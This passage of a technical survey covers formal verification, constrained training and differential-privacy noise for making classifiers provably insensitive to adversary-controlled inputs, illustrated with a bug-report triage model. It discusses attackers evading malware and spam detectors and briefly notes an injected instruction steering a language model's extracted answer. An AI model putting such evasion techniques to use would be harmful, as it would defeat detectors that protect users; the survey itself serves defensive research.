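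| Tool | Models | Time per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and colleagues | Networks with 20 to 1,280 hidden neurons | 1.5 hours to over 13 hours | Settled 99.9% of the input space at 20 neurons, 61% at 80, 24% at 320; no result at 1,280 |
| Fairify (Biswas and Rajan) | 25 networks with 10 to 318 neurons | About 30 minutes at most | 19 falsified, 6 undecided, none certified |
| FairQuant (Kim and colleagues) | 32 networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons | 0.01 seconds to 8 minutes | Counterexamples for all 32; certified between 19% and 99.8% of inputs |
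| BoxQTE (Zhao and colleagues) | Ensembles of 50 trees of depth 3 | Under 0.1 seconds to 9 minutes | Exact shares in all 25 settings; exact invariance in 3 of the 10 that tested for it |

Using boxes also adds work, because each attribute multiplies their number. Fairify needed 16,000 boxes for census data with 13 attributes. For one network with 221 neurons, it attempted eight boxes in half an hour and could not decide any of them. With trees, the corresponding problem is the number of ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Fifty trees with eight leaves each allow 8^50 combinations, or about 10^45. Most of these are empty and the solver can skip them, but Zhao and colleagues still expect the amount of computation to rise steeply for larger ensembles.

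### What ordinary training produces

In the best-known result from these tools, Fairify falsified 19 of 25 networks, left six undecided and certified none. (Biswas and Rajan call the 19 networks "verified", meaning that the tool reached an answer.) With double the time and smaller boxes, it falsified three of the six undecided networks. Kim and colleagues later found counterexamples for all 25, so the undecided networks were falsifiable too.

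This should be expected from ordinary training. All these networks received the controlled feature as an input, and training adjusted their weights only to reduce prediction error. A small leftover influence adds almost nothing to that error, so training does not push it to exactly zero. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites the Fairify result to argue for training methods that build in the guarantee, since verifying a model does not improve it.

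A model is judged "not invariant" whether it uses the feature a great deal or hardly at all. On one credit network, Fairify certified 199 of 201 boxes and found counterexamples in the other two. On one income network, FairQuant could certify only 19% of the inputs and found 71,012 counterexamples.

Cleaning the training data does not solve the problem either. Urban and colleagues took credit records from the largest age group and copied each one, with the same label, for every other age group, so that age carried no information. The eight networks they trained on these records still used age. For loans above 1,000 euros, age could change the decision in 2% to 15% of the input space, with a median of nearly 7%. These shares are approximate because the tool measures a box drawn around each affected region, but the violations are real. A company that trained its triage model on many rewrites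 of each report, all with the same severity label, would probably reduce the influence of tone without eliminating it.

Tree models can ignore a feature entirely without being designed to. Zhao and colleagues found that a model of census income was exactly invariant to race and gender, and that a model of law students' results was exactly invariant to gender. Each proof took less than a tenth of a second, probably because the trees never split on the feature. In that case, anyone could confirm the result by reading the list of splits. A neural network normally has a nonzero weight on every input, so its invariance can't be confirmed just by reading the weights.

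### Counterexamples near a threshold

Most of these verdicts concern the class, and a model that is almost invariant can easily fail a test of class invariance. Suppose tone can move a severity score by at most 0.001, and the threshold for "High" is 7.0. Tone can then move a report with a neutral score of 6.9995 across the threshold. If r includes a continuous quantity, such a report will usually exist somewhere in the domain, and the model fails class invariance even though its scores satisfy a very tight bound. It would pass only if a had no influence anywhere along the boundary. A model whose r takes only a few values can pass more easily, since it may never produce a score that close to 7.0.

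*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the property to avoid such borderline cases. It requires only that no allowed change alters a class the model assigned with confidence above a chosen level κ. For a model with two classes, this follows from a bound on how far the controlled features can move the score. For example, a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the controlled features never move the log-odds by more than that, they cannot overturn a decision made with more than 70% confidence.

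TwoSafe can also check a weaker, symmetric version, which forbids a change of class only if the model is confident in both runs. Under this version, the controlled features may move the log-odds by up to 1.7. *Differential Zonotopes* defends it for settings where people review the low-confidence cases. In triage, a reporter with a trivial bug could then get the report read just by making the model unsure, the same trick that works on the Provenance Gate's alerts. An attacker could also turn a serious report's confident "High" into an unsure "Low" without violating the property, which would bury the report if the queue sorts by class alone. Athavale and colleagues' original version rules out this second attack.

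### When the adversary chooses the input

FairQuant and BoxQTE both report a share of inputs rather than a bare verdict, but even a small share of violating inputs can contain a huge number of violations. In one of Zhao and colleagues' credit models, age made no difference to 99.96% of inputs, yet BoxQTE took 32 seconds to map the rest and draw 999,987 counterexamples from it. Four testing tools that search for violations without a proof each ran for an hour on the same model and found between 12 and 1,930. On a law-school model where the unaffected share was 99.91%, two of the four missed every violation.

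The number of inputs a verifier leaves undecided can be just as large. FairQuant certified 99.80% of the inputs of one credit network and found only nine counterexamples. But that dataset's domain has over 435 trillion possible applicants, so the 0.19% left undecided is more than 800 billion applicants.

The share also treats every combination of inputs as equally likely, but adversaries do not choose inputs at random. A reporter with only one bug can manipulate the result only if that bug's r lies in a violating region, while a reporter who has found ten bugs can submit one whose r does. Violations also tend to lie near the decision boundary, where an adversary gains most from a small change. Urban and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both note that their tools could weight inputs by how common they are. That would give a better estimate for honest reports but would not bound what an adversary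 can do.

The map of certified regions is more useful than the share. If a report's r lies in a certified region, its class is safe from manipulation, and checking this requires no new proof. An auditor could also use the map to find past decisions that someone could have manipulated.

### The largest models with a global proof

FairQuant's largest network has 10,000 hidden neurons, and the tool classified its whole input domain in 101 seconds, 97.59% as fair and 2.40% as unfair. The small size of the domain makes this less impressive. The unfair share consists of 15 counterexamples, which implies that the substantive features have only about 625 possible combinations. Running the network on all of them, once for each value of the controlled feature, would have given the same answer.

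The size of the input space can matter more than the size of the network. Urban and colleagues got no result in 13 hours for their 1,280-neuron network on the full input space. When they restricted the analysis to a slice covering 0.009% of that space, defined by age, race, type of work and other features, they got a result for over 99.9% of the slice in about seven minutes.

For continuous inputs, TwoSafe appears to handle the largest networks as of 2026. It works on networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or with six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs, while the earlier method of Athavale and colleagues reached 15 ReLUs. But TwoSafe proves that confident decisions survive small changes to the whole input, and an adversary can set the controlled features to any value. The largest models proven to have exact class invariance over a full domain appear to be two of Zhao and colleagues' 50-tree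 ensembles, the census model and the law-student model. None of the networks that Fairify or FairQuant checked passed.

Local proofs scale to much larger models. Once r is fixed to one report, the result of the first run is a known number, so the solver needs only one copy of the model. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) covers image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. For a given image, its tool proves that a set of pixels can vary within a fixed range without changing the class, but it often marks pixels as "unknown" because the solver runs out of time. The range is also limited, to a change of 0.25 per pixel in one example, whereas a reporter can rewrite the controlled text completely.

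None of these tools is close to handling a language model that reads whole reports. They expect a fixed list of numbers or categories as input, and a report of up to 5,000 words has far too many possible versions to divide into boxes. A company could still verify a small model that computes the final score from a dozen extracted fields. The proof would cover only that step, and any field that a language model filled in from the reporter's narrative would have to count as a controlled feature.

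## Training a model so that the guarantee holds

Because verification doesn't improve a model, some researchers restrict training so that it can produce only models with the desired property. This works for several properties weaker than exact invariance, but the method meant to achieve exact invariance for neural networks has gaps in its proof.

### Scores that added content can only raise

Malware authors often hide a malicious program by padding it with harmless code, which a detector may count as evidence of innocence. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, blocked this trick with a monotone classifier. Write x ≤ x′ if every feature of x′ is at least as large as the same feature of x. A classifier f is monotone if

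x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the features record what a program contains, adding content can only increase them, so the score can only rise. Microsoft explains in a description of such models that an attacker has to remove malicious features instead, which may break the malware.

Choosing the features takes as much care as designing the classifier. Incer and colleagues kept only those that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction, which meant dropping five of 13 categories. For example, an attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't forge one, so they used the feature "not signed by this company". Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, warn against proportions, because an attacker can lower the share of one byte by adding text made of other bytes. Substitutions cause a similar problem.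 An attacker who can swap one system call for an equivalent one can lower the count of either call, but not their combined count.

Averages have the same weakness as proportions. Suppose a triage model rates each comment on a report for evidence of severity, and the only comment so far scores 0.9. Adding fifty empty comments rated 0.1 lowers the average to 0.12, but the maximum stays at 0.9. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a detector for Android malware on this idea. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission the app requests, into a list of numbers without looking at the other features. It then takes the largest number in each position across all the lists and adds these up with weights that cannot be negative. An attacker who knew the whole model could disguise 96.5% of the malware caught by a version without the restriction on weights,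 but none of the malware caught by the monotone version. When they restricted only the last layer of an older network, it lost more than half its performance and the attacker still evaded it every time.

Monotone detectors miss more malware because they cannot use evidence that software is harmless. In the tests by Incer and colleagues, the share of malware detected fell from 74.6% to 61.9% at a false positive rate of about 1%, partly because of the dropped features. Herzog and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The score fell from 48.1 to 38.4, a loss of 20%, while monotone versions of three older kinds of detector lost between 23% and 65%. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one plus others, a monotone detector cannot flag the malicious app without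 also flagging the harmless one. This affected 32% of the malware when the detector used only 10,000 features, but 3% when it could use any feature.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of their lost detections by flagging a program if either an ordinary or a monotone classifier flagged it. Together, the classifiers caught 73% of the malware, though an attacker could still lower that by 17 percentage points by disguising programs. A triage system could similarly use the higher of an ordinary and a monotone score, so that no comment could push a report below its monotone score.

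Monotonicity is enough if a company worries only about an attacker sinking a report with comments that call it a duplicate. If a₀ means "no comments", a monotone score satisfies f(r, a) ≥ f(r, a₀), which is the guarantee against suppression with δ = 0. It doesn't prevent promotion. Incer and colleagues assumed that hardly anyone wants a harmless program flagged, but a bug reporter does want a harmless bug ranked highly, and the alarming comments they add can raise a monotone score but never lower it. Requiring that added content never raise the score either would make the score constant in that content, which is exact invariance. Monotonicity also doesn't protect against someone who can delete or rewrite evidence, and it stops a truthful comment from lowering a score.

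### Training, verifying and repairing

To limit promotion without ignoring the feature, the training has to cap how far the score can move. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, call this property stability. If two inputs x and x′ differ only in feature j, their scores must satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c.

The guarantee is global and covers every value of the feature. A score that is stable and monotone in a comment feature stays between f(r, a₀) and f(r, a₀) + c. If the adversary can change several features, the total allowance is the sum of their individual allowances.

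Chen and colleagues apply stability mainly to features that are easy to alter, such as the length of a Twitter profile. They treat the number of followers as hard to alter, and allow the spam score only to fall as that number grows. They also define a high-confidence property, which requires a "malicious" verdict with at least 98% probability to survive a change to the easily altered features. Like monotonicity, this property works in one direction only. A redundancy property extends it to attackers who change several of these features at once, provided they leave at least one group of the features unchanged.

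The model is a set of rules, each of which adds an amount R to the score when its conditions hold. Training runs in a loop:

1. Add a small decision tree to improve accuracy, and write it as rules.
2. Have a solver search for two inputs that violate the property. If it proves that there are none, go back to step 1, or stop if the model has all its planned trees.
3. Turn the counterexample into a constraint on the amounts R.
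4. Retrain for one pass through the data under all the constraints collected so far, then return to step 2.

In one example, the model detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. More background threads should never make a site less suspicious, but the solver finds that a site with three threads scores lower than the same site with one. If the rules that apply to the one-thread site add up to R₁ and those for the three-thread site add up to R₂, the new constraint is R₁ ≤ R₂. This constraint also fixes every other pair of inputs that triggers the same two sets of rules.

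The loop can fail because the constraints may contradict each other. But when it returns a model, the solver has just proved the property for that model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well training went. Chen and colleagues obtained 15 such models on three datasets. Each cell below gives the share of malicious items caught, followed by the false positive rate.

| Task | Records | Features | No property | Stability | All properties |
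|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites | 4,000 | 7 | 100%, 0.3% | 100%, 0.3% | 100%, 3.2% |
| Spam accounts | 40,000 | 15 | 87.0%, 2.3% | 86.0%, 2.1% | 81.6%, 2.4% |
| Spam links | 422,672 | 25 | 99.0%, 1.5% | 92.9%, 3.3% | not reported |

The losses look modest, but the strength of the guarantee depends on c. For the mining websites c is 0.1, which could raise a probability of 50% to at most 52.5%. For the two spam tasks c is 8, and since f is on the log-odds scale, changing a single cheap feature could raise an account's probability of being spam from 2% to 98%. The account detector has eight such features. The high-confidence property is much stricter here, because training enforces it by limiting any fall in the score to about 3.9.

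Bounding a feature's influence can still work better than removing the feature. When Chen and colleagues removed the four features that are easy to manipulate from the spam-link task, a comparable model caught 79.9% of the spam. The high-confidence model kept those features and caught 97.6%, although its false positive rate was 5.4%. It also had a higher AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold (0.986 against 0.961).

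Training this way also takes much longer. The median time was 25 minutes for the mining websites, 29 hours for the spam accounts and three days for the spam links, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model. The models are also small, with at most ten trees. For neural networks, Chen and colleagues tried an existing method called DL2, which penalises violations found during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network has none. They found violations in every network it produced for the spam-link task.

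### Certificates for one record at a time

Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, also train with DL2, but they add a proof for each record. Their system, LCIFR, has an encoder that converts a record into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a classifier that sees only the code. During training, the encoder learns to give similar codes to records that differ only in a sensitive feature. Certifying a record x then takes two steps:

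1. A solver computes ε, the greatest distance between the code of x and the code of any record that counts as similar to x.
2. A second search proves that the classifier gives the same class to every code within ε of the code of x.

Together these prove that changing the sensitive feature of x cannot change x's class. The team building the classifier needs only the codes and ε, so it doesn't have to know which features are sensitive.

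In one set of tests, two records could count as similar even if they differed in categories such as race. Training with LCIFR raised the share of test records with a certificate from 79.9% to 100% on census data, from 64.1% to 99.8% on health data, and from 25.6% to 51.1% on law students' records. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Even the 100% result consists of local guarantees, as Ruoss and colleagues say. The training makes certificates easier to obtain, but each proof covers one record, and an adversary can submit a record unlike any in the test set. Certifying each report on arrival would be quick for models this small. Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per record on average, so 1,000 reports would take about 20 minutes at most.

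The company would also need a rule for reports that fail certification. If it scored those with the neutral setting a₀, it might as well use a₀ for every report, because a certified report already gets the class it would have at a₀.

### Starting from an invariant network

Zhang and Sun want a global guarantee without verifying the trained network. They start from a network that provably ignores the sensitive feature s and try to train it without introducing dependence on s. During training, they apply randomised response, a technique from privacy research, to s. If s has k possible values, then each time they use a record, they keep the true value with probability e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1) and otherwise replace it with one of the other values at random. After training, the model is given the true value.

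Their argument has five steps. A gradient here is the rate at which the output changes with one of the network's weights.

| Step | Claim | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 3.1 | Some starting weights make the network ignore s | Exact: if all weights are zero, the output is constant |
| Lemma 3.2 | If every neuron that feeds the output ignores s, so does the output | Exact |
| Lemma 3.3 | An update keeps the network invariant if, for each weight, the gradients under the different values of s are equal or sum to zero | True to first order only |
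| Theorem 3.4 | If γ makes certain gradients zero on average, the updated network is "expected to be" invariant | True in expectation, and only as a variance goes to zero |
| Proposition 3.5 | Training an invariant network this way always gives an invariant network | Does not follow from Theorem 3.4 |

Lemma 3.3 replaces the change in the output with a linear approximation. The error from one small step may be tiny, but training takes many steps, and exact invariance allows no error. Theorem 3.4 also assumes that an average over the random values of s describes an actual batch of records. Zhang and Sun bound the difference with Chebyshev's inequality, under which the chance that a neuron's value moves by more than τ is at most σ²/(δτ²), where σ² is the variance and δ is the number of records sampled. A larger sample makes large movements rare but cannot rule out small ones, because the bound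 becomes useless as τ approaches zero. Finding γ can also be a problem, because the method has a separate equation for each affected weight but only one unknown.

The simplest possible model shows how the argument fails. Let

f = w₁r + w₂s,

where s is +1 or −1, the correct answer y is also +1 or −1, and both weights start at zero. The model is then exactly invariant. Suppose training reduces the squared error ½(f − y)². After one step with learning rate η on n records,

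w₂ = (η/n) · Σ yᵢŝᵢ,

where ŝᵢ is the randomised value of s for record i. For this to be zero on average whatever the data, each ŝᵢ has to be a fair coin flip, which means γ = 0. The sum is then a sum of random signs. Zhang and Sun use batches of 64 records and a learning rate of 0.01. With those settings the sum is exactly zero only about 10% of the time, and otherwise w₂ typically ends up around 0.001 in size. The linear approximation is exact for this model, so sampling alone breaks the invariance. Later steps add more noise, and w₂ could return to zero only by chance. Any report whose w₁r lies within |w₂| of the decision threshold now changes class with s.

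The experiments don't settle the matter. Fairify proved all six initial networks invariant, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each, but those networks had not yet learned anything. The census income network was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone, and the reoffending network was 55.6% accurate. Training raised these figures to 83.2% and 67.8%, compared with 83.3% and 72.5% for ordinary training. On the census data, it took 2% longer than ordinary training.

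Zhang and Sun then changed the sensitive feature of every record in the test sets, and no decision changed in any of the nine combinations of dataset and feature. They did not verify the trained networks because they considered Proposition 3.5 sufficient. The census test set has 6,512 records, so the test alone cannot rule out violations in up to about 0.05% of such records, which an adversary would look for.

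Their comparison with LCIFR is also doubtful. They report that LCIFR treats only 51.1% of law students fairly, the same figure Ruoss and colleagues give for the share with a certificate. A record without a certificate may still get the same decision whatever the value of its sensitive feature.

The method probably makes the influence of s very small, so its networks would be a good starting point for a final check. Verifying them could be slow. On one ordinarily trained census network, Fairify got through only 21 of 16,000 boxes in three hours. A company could instead delete s after training, rather than before it, by setting every first-layer weight on s to zero. The network would then be exactly invariant to s, and its accuracy would hardly change if s had almost no influence beforehand.

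## Bounding the influence of controlled features with differential privacy

Zhang and Sun randomise the sensitive feature during training, then give the finished model its true value. If the company also randomises the feature whenever the model makes a decision, it gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on how training went. The model receives only a noisy version of the controlled feature, so the feature can change the probability of any decision by at most a fixed factor. This bound holds for every possible report and for models of any size, but the noise also means the model gets less information from honest reporters.

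### The definition, applied to one report

Differential privacy, the source of the multiplicative bound, is a theory about databases. The standard textbook is *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014). A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and for every set S of outcomes,

Pr[A(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

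With δ = 0, this is the multiplicative bound. Here δ is a small probability, not the tolerated change in score it stood for earlier. It allows the probability of rare outcomes to change by more than a factor of e^ε. Some kinds of noise, such as normally distributed noise, require δ > 0.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applied this definition to a single model input, treating the input as the database and its features as the records. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) later showed that a generalised form of differential privacy and a natural definition of robustness for randomised classifiers are the same condition, so methods for one carry over to the other. For the triage queue, only the controlled features need to count as records.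 Two neighbouring databases are then two versions of the same report that differ in one controlled feature and have the same r.

### Randomised response on one feature

Suppose the report form has a box that reporters tick if they work for a known security laboratory. Nobody checks the claim, so the box is a controlled feature. Before the model runs, the company's code applies randomised response, keeping the reporter's answer with probability 0.75 and flipping it otherwise. The model receives "yes" with probability 0.75 if the reporter ticked the box and 0.25 if not, and for "no" the two probabilities are swapped. The largest ratio between the two probabilities is 0.75/0.25, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

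The model now reads the noisy answer together with r and decides whether to flag the report for a person. If it flags this report with probability p₁ after a noisy "yes" and p₀ after a noisy "no", the overall probabilities are

box ticked: 0.75p₁ + 0.25p₀
box empty: 0.25p₁ + 0.75p₀.

If a report has a flag probability of 0.30, changing the box can lower it to no less than 0.10. It reaches 0.10 when the model flags the report only after a noisy "yes" (p₁ = 0.4 and p₀ = 0). The bound also applies to the outcome "not flagged", whose probability of 0.70 cannot fall below 0.233, so the flag probability cannot rise above 0.767. The same mechanism therefore limits both suppression and promotion, but a factor of 3 still leaves the reporter a lot of influence.

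For a feature with more than two values, the company can use Zhang and Sun's formula for the keep probability, with ε in place of γ. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) applies it to race and ethnicity records with six categories. At e^ε = 3, a six-valued feature keeps its true value only 37.5% of the time.

The calculation for the box did not depend on how the model arrives at p₁ and p₀. This is an instance of post-processing, the general property that no computation on the output of a differentially private procedure can weaken its guarantee. For a given r, the model's decision depends only on the noisy answer and any randomness in the model. Each noisy answer is at most three times as likely under one setting of the box as under the other, so the same is true of each decision. The argument holds for every r, so the guarantee is global. Like the proof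 for deletion, the argument also covers a hosted model. Noise is added only to the box, so the crash result and the list of affected versions reach the model unchanged.

Lowering the keep probability to 0.5 makes the noisy answer a coin flip, which gives ε = 0 and therefore exact invariance. Deleting the box gives the same guarantee without feeding the model a meaningless input, so deletion is the better choice for a company that wants ε = 0.

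### From random decisions to stable scores and labels

Random decisions are awkward in a queue because two identical reports can get different results. As with a randomised model behind the Provenance Gate, the company would have to store the first result and reuse it, but a reworded copy of the same report is hard to recognise. Without reuse, each new draw gives the box another chance to affect the result, and the factor bounding its influence on the whole set of results is 3ⁿ after n draws.

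It could also average over the noise. For one box this takes two runs of the model, one with "yes" and one with "no", weighted 0.75 and 0.25. If the two runs give scores s₁ and s₀, ticking the box changes the average by

(0.75s₁ + 0.25s₀) − (0.25s₁ + 0.75s₀) = 0.5(s₁ − s₀).

Averaging thus halves the influence of the box, and the result involves no chance. An averaged model is no longer differentially private in its own right, because its output is a fixed number. But Lecuyer and colleagues proved that its score still obeys a bound. If the output of A always lies between 0 and b, and x and x′ are neighbouring inputs, then

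E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + bδ.

The proof writes the average of a non-negative quantity as the area under its tail probabilities and applies the definition at every threshold t:

E[A(x)] = ∫₀ᵇ Pr[A(x) > t] dt ≤ ∫₀ᵇ (e^ε · Pr[A(x′) > t] + δ) dt = e^ε · E[A(x′)] + bδ.

With e^ε = 3 and δ = 0, a report with an average severity of 6.9 could fall as low as 2.3 if the reporter changed the box. Applying the lemma to 10 minus the score shows that it could rise as high as about 9.0. The lemma applies only to nonnegative outputs. An earlier version of the paper wrongly extended it to negative ones, and the corrected version bounds the positive and negative parts separately. A company whose model produces log-odds, as Chen and colleagues' model does, could convert them to probabilities first.

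A tight bound on the score requires a lot of noise unless the model already limits the effect of the box. Suppose the box is allowed to move the averaged score by at most 0.2 points. If the company knows nothing about the model, it must assume s₁ and s₀ could differ by the full 10 points. With keep probability q, the averaged score can then move by up to 10(2q − 1), so q can be at most 0.51, and the reported value carries almost no information about the box. If training had capped the effect of the box at one point, q could be as high as 0.6.

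For a classifier, the company mainly wants to know whether the label can change. When the adversary changes one feature, the average probability of the leading class k can shrink by a factor of e^ε, while that of a rival can grow by the same factor. The label is therefore safe if

E[Aₖ(x)] > e^{2ε} · max E[Aᵢ(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ,

where the maximum is over the rival classes i. This is the certification condition of PixelDP, the system that Lecuyer and colleagues built. In the example, the leading class has to be more than nine times as probable as its rival, so a two-class label gets a certificate only above 0.90. A report flagged with an average probability of 0.85 would not qualify.

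For two classes this is stricter than necessary. The probabilities sum to 1, so if the leading class has probability p, the adversary cannot raise the other class's probability above 3(1 − p), which is below one half whenever p is above 0.833. PixelDP's treatment of normally distributed noise is also loose, and *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) certifies changes up to five times as large with a sharper analysis. The limit on probabilities holds for every report, but under either condition the label certificate is local, because whether a label can flip depends on how clear-cut that report is.

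### When noise is better than deletion

Adding noise to a controlled feature is better than deleting it only if the feature carries useful information. Suppose 10% of reports are serious, and reporters tick the laboratory box on 60% of the serious ones and 20% of the rest. A model that uses the box directly can raise its estimate for a ticked report from 10% to 25%. With randomised response, the model receives "yes" for 55% of serious reports and 35% of the others, so a noisy "yes" raises the estimate to only about 15%, a third of the increase without noise. Deleting the feature would leave the estimate at 10%.

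Those figures assume that reporters fill in the form honestly. Once people learn that ticking the box helps, more of them will tick it, and noise cannot restore the lost information. If everyone ticks it, the company is giving its model random answers that don't help it. Noise therefore works best on features that an adversary could fake but most reporters have little reason to fake. The spam-link features of Chen and colleagues, described above, were useful in this way, since bounding their influence caught far more spam than removing them.

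Recent work on classifiers with private inputs gives some idea of how much the added noise reduces accuracy. In local differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before sending it to anyone. In *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), Zheng and Hu calculate how often an already trained classifier still gives the right answer on such data. The same mathematics applies to triage, but the company has to add the noise, because a dishonest reporter would skip that step.

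Their method first finds a region around the true input in which the classifier's answer doesn't change, then calculates how often the noisy input stays inside it. One test used a logistic regression that predicts strokes from six numerical features, with noise added only to age and body mass index. For a 79-year-old patient, the prediction stayed the same at any body mass index as long as the noisy age was above 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise on body mass index therefore did not affect this patient's prediction, but deleting the feature would not have affected it either. Noise damages predictions most when the model relies heavily on the noisy feature, which is also when a company has the most reason to keep that feature.

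The type of noise also affects how close values stay to the truth, even when the bound on influence is the same. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 2, adding Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, keeps a value within 0.3 of the truth about 45% of the time. A "piecewise" mechanism, which draws most of its values from a narrow interval near the truth, does so 86% of the time. In Zheng and Hu's case studies, the piecewise mechanism generally preserved the most accuracy.

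### Several features, numbers and free text

The factors multiply when an adversary controls several features, a property known as group privacy. With five boxes, each kept with probability 0.75, the total factor is 3⁵ = 243. A flag probability of 0.30 could then fall to about 0.001 or rise to 0.997. PixelDP's condition would certify a two-class label only if the label's probability exceeded 0.99998.

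To keep the total factor at 3, the company would have to lower each keep probability to about 0.555. The model would then receive all five answers unchanged about 5% of the time, compared with 3% if they were coin flips. Five boxes have only 32 combinations, so the company could still compute the average exactly by running the model on all of them, which would take 32,000 runs a day for 1,000 reports. Twenty boxes would need more than a million runs per report, so the company would have to estimate the average from a random sample.

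Numerical features usually need more noise because a reporter can move them across their whole range. Qin and Bai (2026), in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging*, give the standard method. If d features each lie between u and v and share a total budget of ε, the company adds Laplace noise of scale d(v − u)/ε to each. If the only such feature were a report's length, ranging from 0 to 5,000 words, the noise at e^ε = 3 would change it by about 4,600 words on average. With five such features sharing the same budget, the noise in each would be about five times as large relative to its range. Some of the classifiers Qin and Bai train on data with this noise do worse than random guessing, and one of their remedies is to reverse those classifiers' answers.

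The problem grows with the number of features. Zheng and Hu added noise to all 49 pixels of tiny images of digits. Even with their best mechanism, the guaranteed chance of keeping the right answer began to rise noticeably only when ε exceeded 4 per pixel. If an adversary controls every pixel, the total ε is 196, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 10⁸⁵ and makes the bound useless against manipulation. Measured accuracy was higher than guaranteed accuracy, but that doesn't tighten the bound on influence.

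Free text is worse still, because noise on individual words destroys the text and barely limits a reporter who can rewrite all of it. If the company applied randomised response to each word with e^ε = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would keep each word with probability 0.00006, so on average fewer than one of the 5,000 words in a long report would survive. The factor for the whole text would still be 3⁵⁰⁰⁰, a number with 2,386 digits.

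A company could instead reduce the text to one bit before adding noise. A language model might read the narrative and answer a fixed question, such as whether the reporter describes an attack that works without a login. The company's code would then apply randomised response to the answer and pass only the result to the triage model. The answer is "yes" or "no" however the reporter rewrites the narrative, so the factor stays at 3. An injected instruction could control only that answer.

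This is a safer version of the yes-or-no relaxation in FIDES, because a noisy bit can change the probability that anyone reads the report by at most a known factor. But the design is very restrictive, because two such questions raise the factor to 9 and the model loses everything in the narrative that the questions don't cover.

### Noise inside a network

Lecuyer and colleagues, by contrast, designed PixelDP to protect image classifiers against an attacker who could slightly alter any pixel, so they could not leave part of the input untouched. They added noise to the image or, more often, to the output of the network's first layer.

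The right amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of whatever comes before it. For a layer g, this is the largest value of

Δ = ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of different inputs, where the bars measure the size of a change. To protect against changes of size L, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of √2 · ΔL/ε. With the noise fixed, an attack twice as large doubles ε. Training also has to hold Δ fixed. Otherwise the network learns to amplify its signals before the noise arrives, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee itself needs noise only when the network makes predictions, but networks trained without it had almost no certified accuracy.

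For ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small network that adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. They placed this network in front of Google's pretrained image classifier, Inception-v3, and briefly fine-tuned the classifier to work with it. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so the guarantee also holds for the classifier's output. In 2018 this was the first certified defence to work at this scale.

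| Size of change the noise was set for | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|
| No defence | 77.5% |
| 0.1 | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 37.7% |

With the noise set for changes of size 0.1, the network was both correct and certified on 59% of pictures against changes smaller than 0.09. A change of 0.1 is equivalent to moving one colour value of one pixel by a tenth of its range, while flipping a yes-or-no feature is a change of 1. PixelDP shows that the approach scales to large models, but it is poor evidence that models can tolerate the noise needed to protect against an adversary who sets features freely. A company that knows which features are controlled has an easier task, because it can add noise to only those features.

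Certified predictions were also slow. On a smaller image network, they typically took about 300 noisy runs and 42 times as long as a single run. Choosing a label without a certificate took 25 runs. Because the certificate relies on sampling, it has some chance of being wrong, which more runs can reduce. The δ in the definition adds no further chance of error, because the certification condition already accounts for its worst-case effect.

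Lecuyer and colleagues advised placing the noise early, because the sensitivity of many layers together is hard to bound. A common method multiplies the bounds for the separate layers, and the product can become extremely large. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured the problem in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Standard self-attention, a central part of a transformer, has no finite sensitivity over all inputs, so they modified it and limited the weights during training. A model with 145 million parameters and a proven sensitivity below 10 predicted the next piece of text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they loosened the limits enough to match the unconstrained model's accuracy, the proven bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

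The true sensitivity is probably far smaller than the proven bound of 10²⁶⁴, since no value inside the constrained network exceeded 160 on one large batch of text. But the noise has to be scaled to the proven bound, and that much noise would erase all useful information. Adding noise to the final severity score instead avoids calculating a bound for the network, because a score between 0 and 10 can't change by more than 10 points. However, noise large enough to hide a ten-point change would also hide the effect of r.

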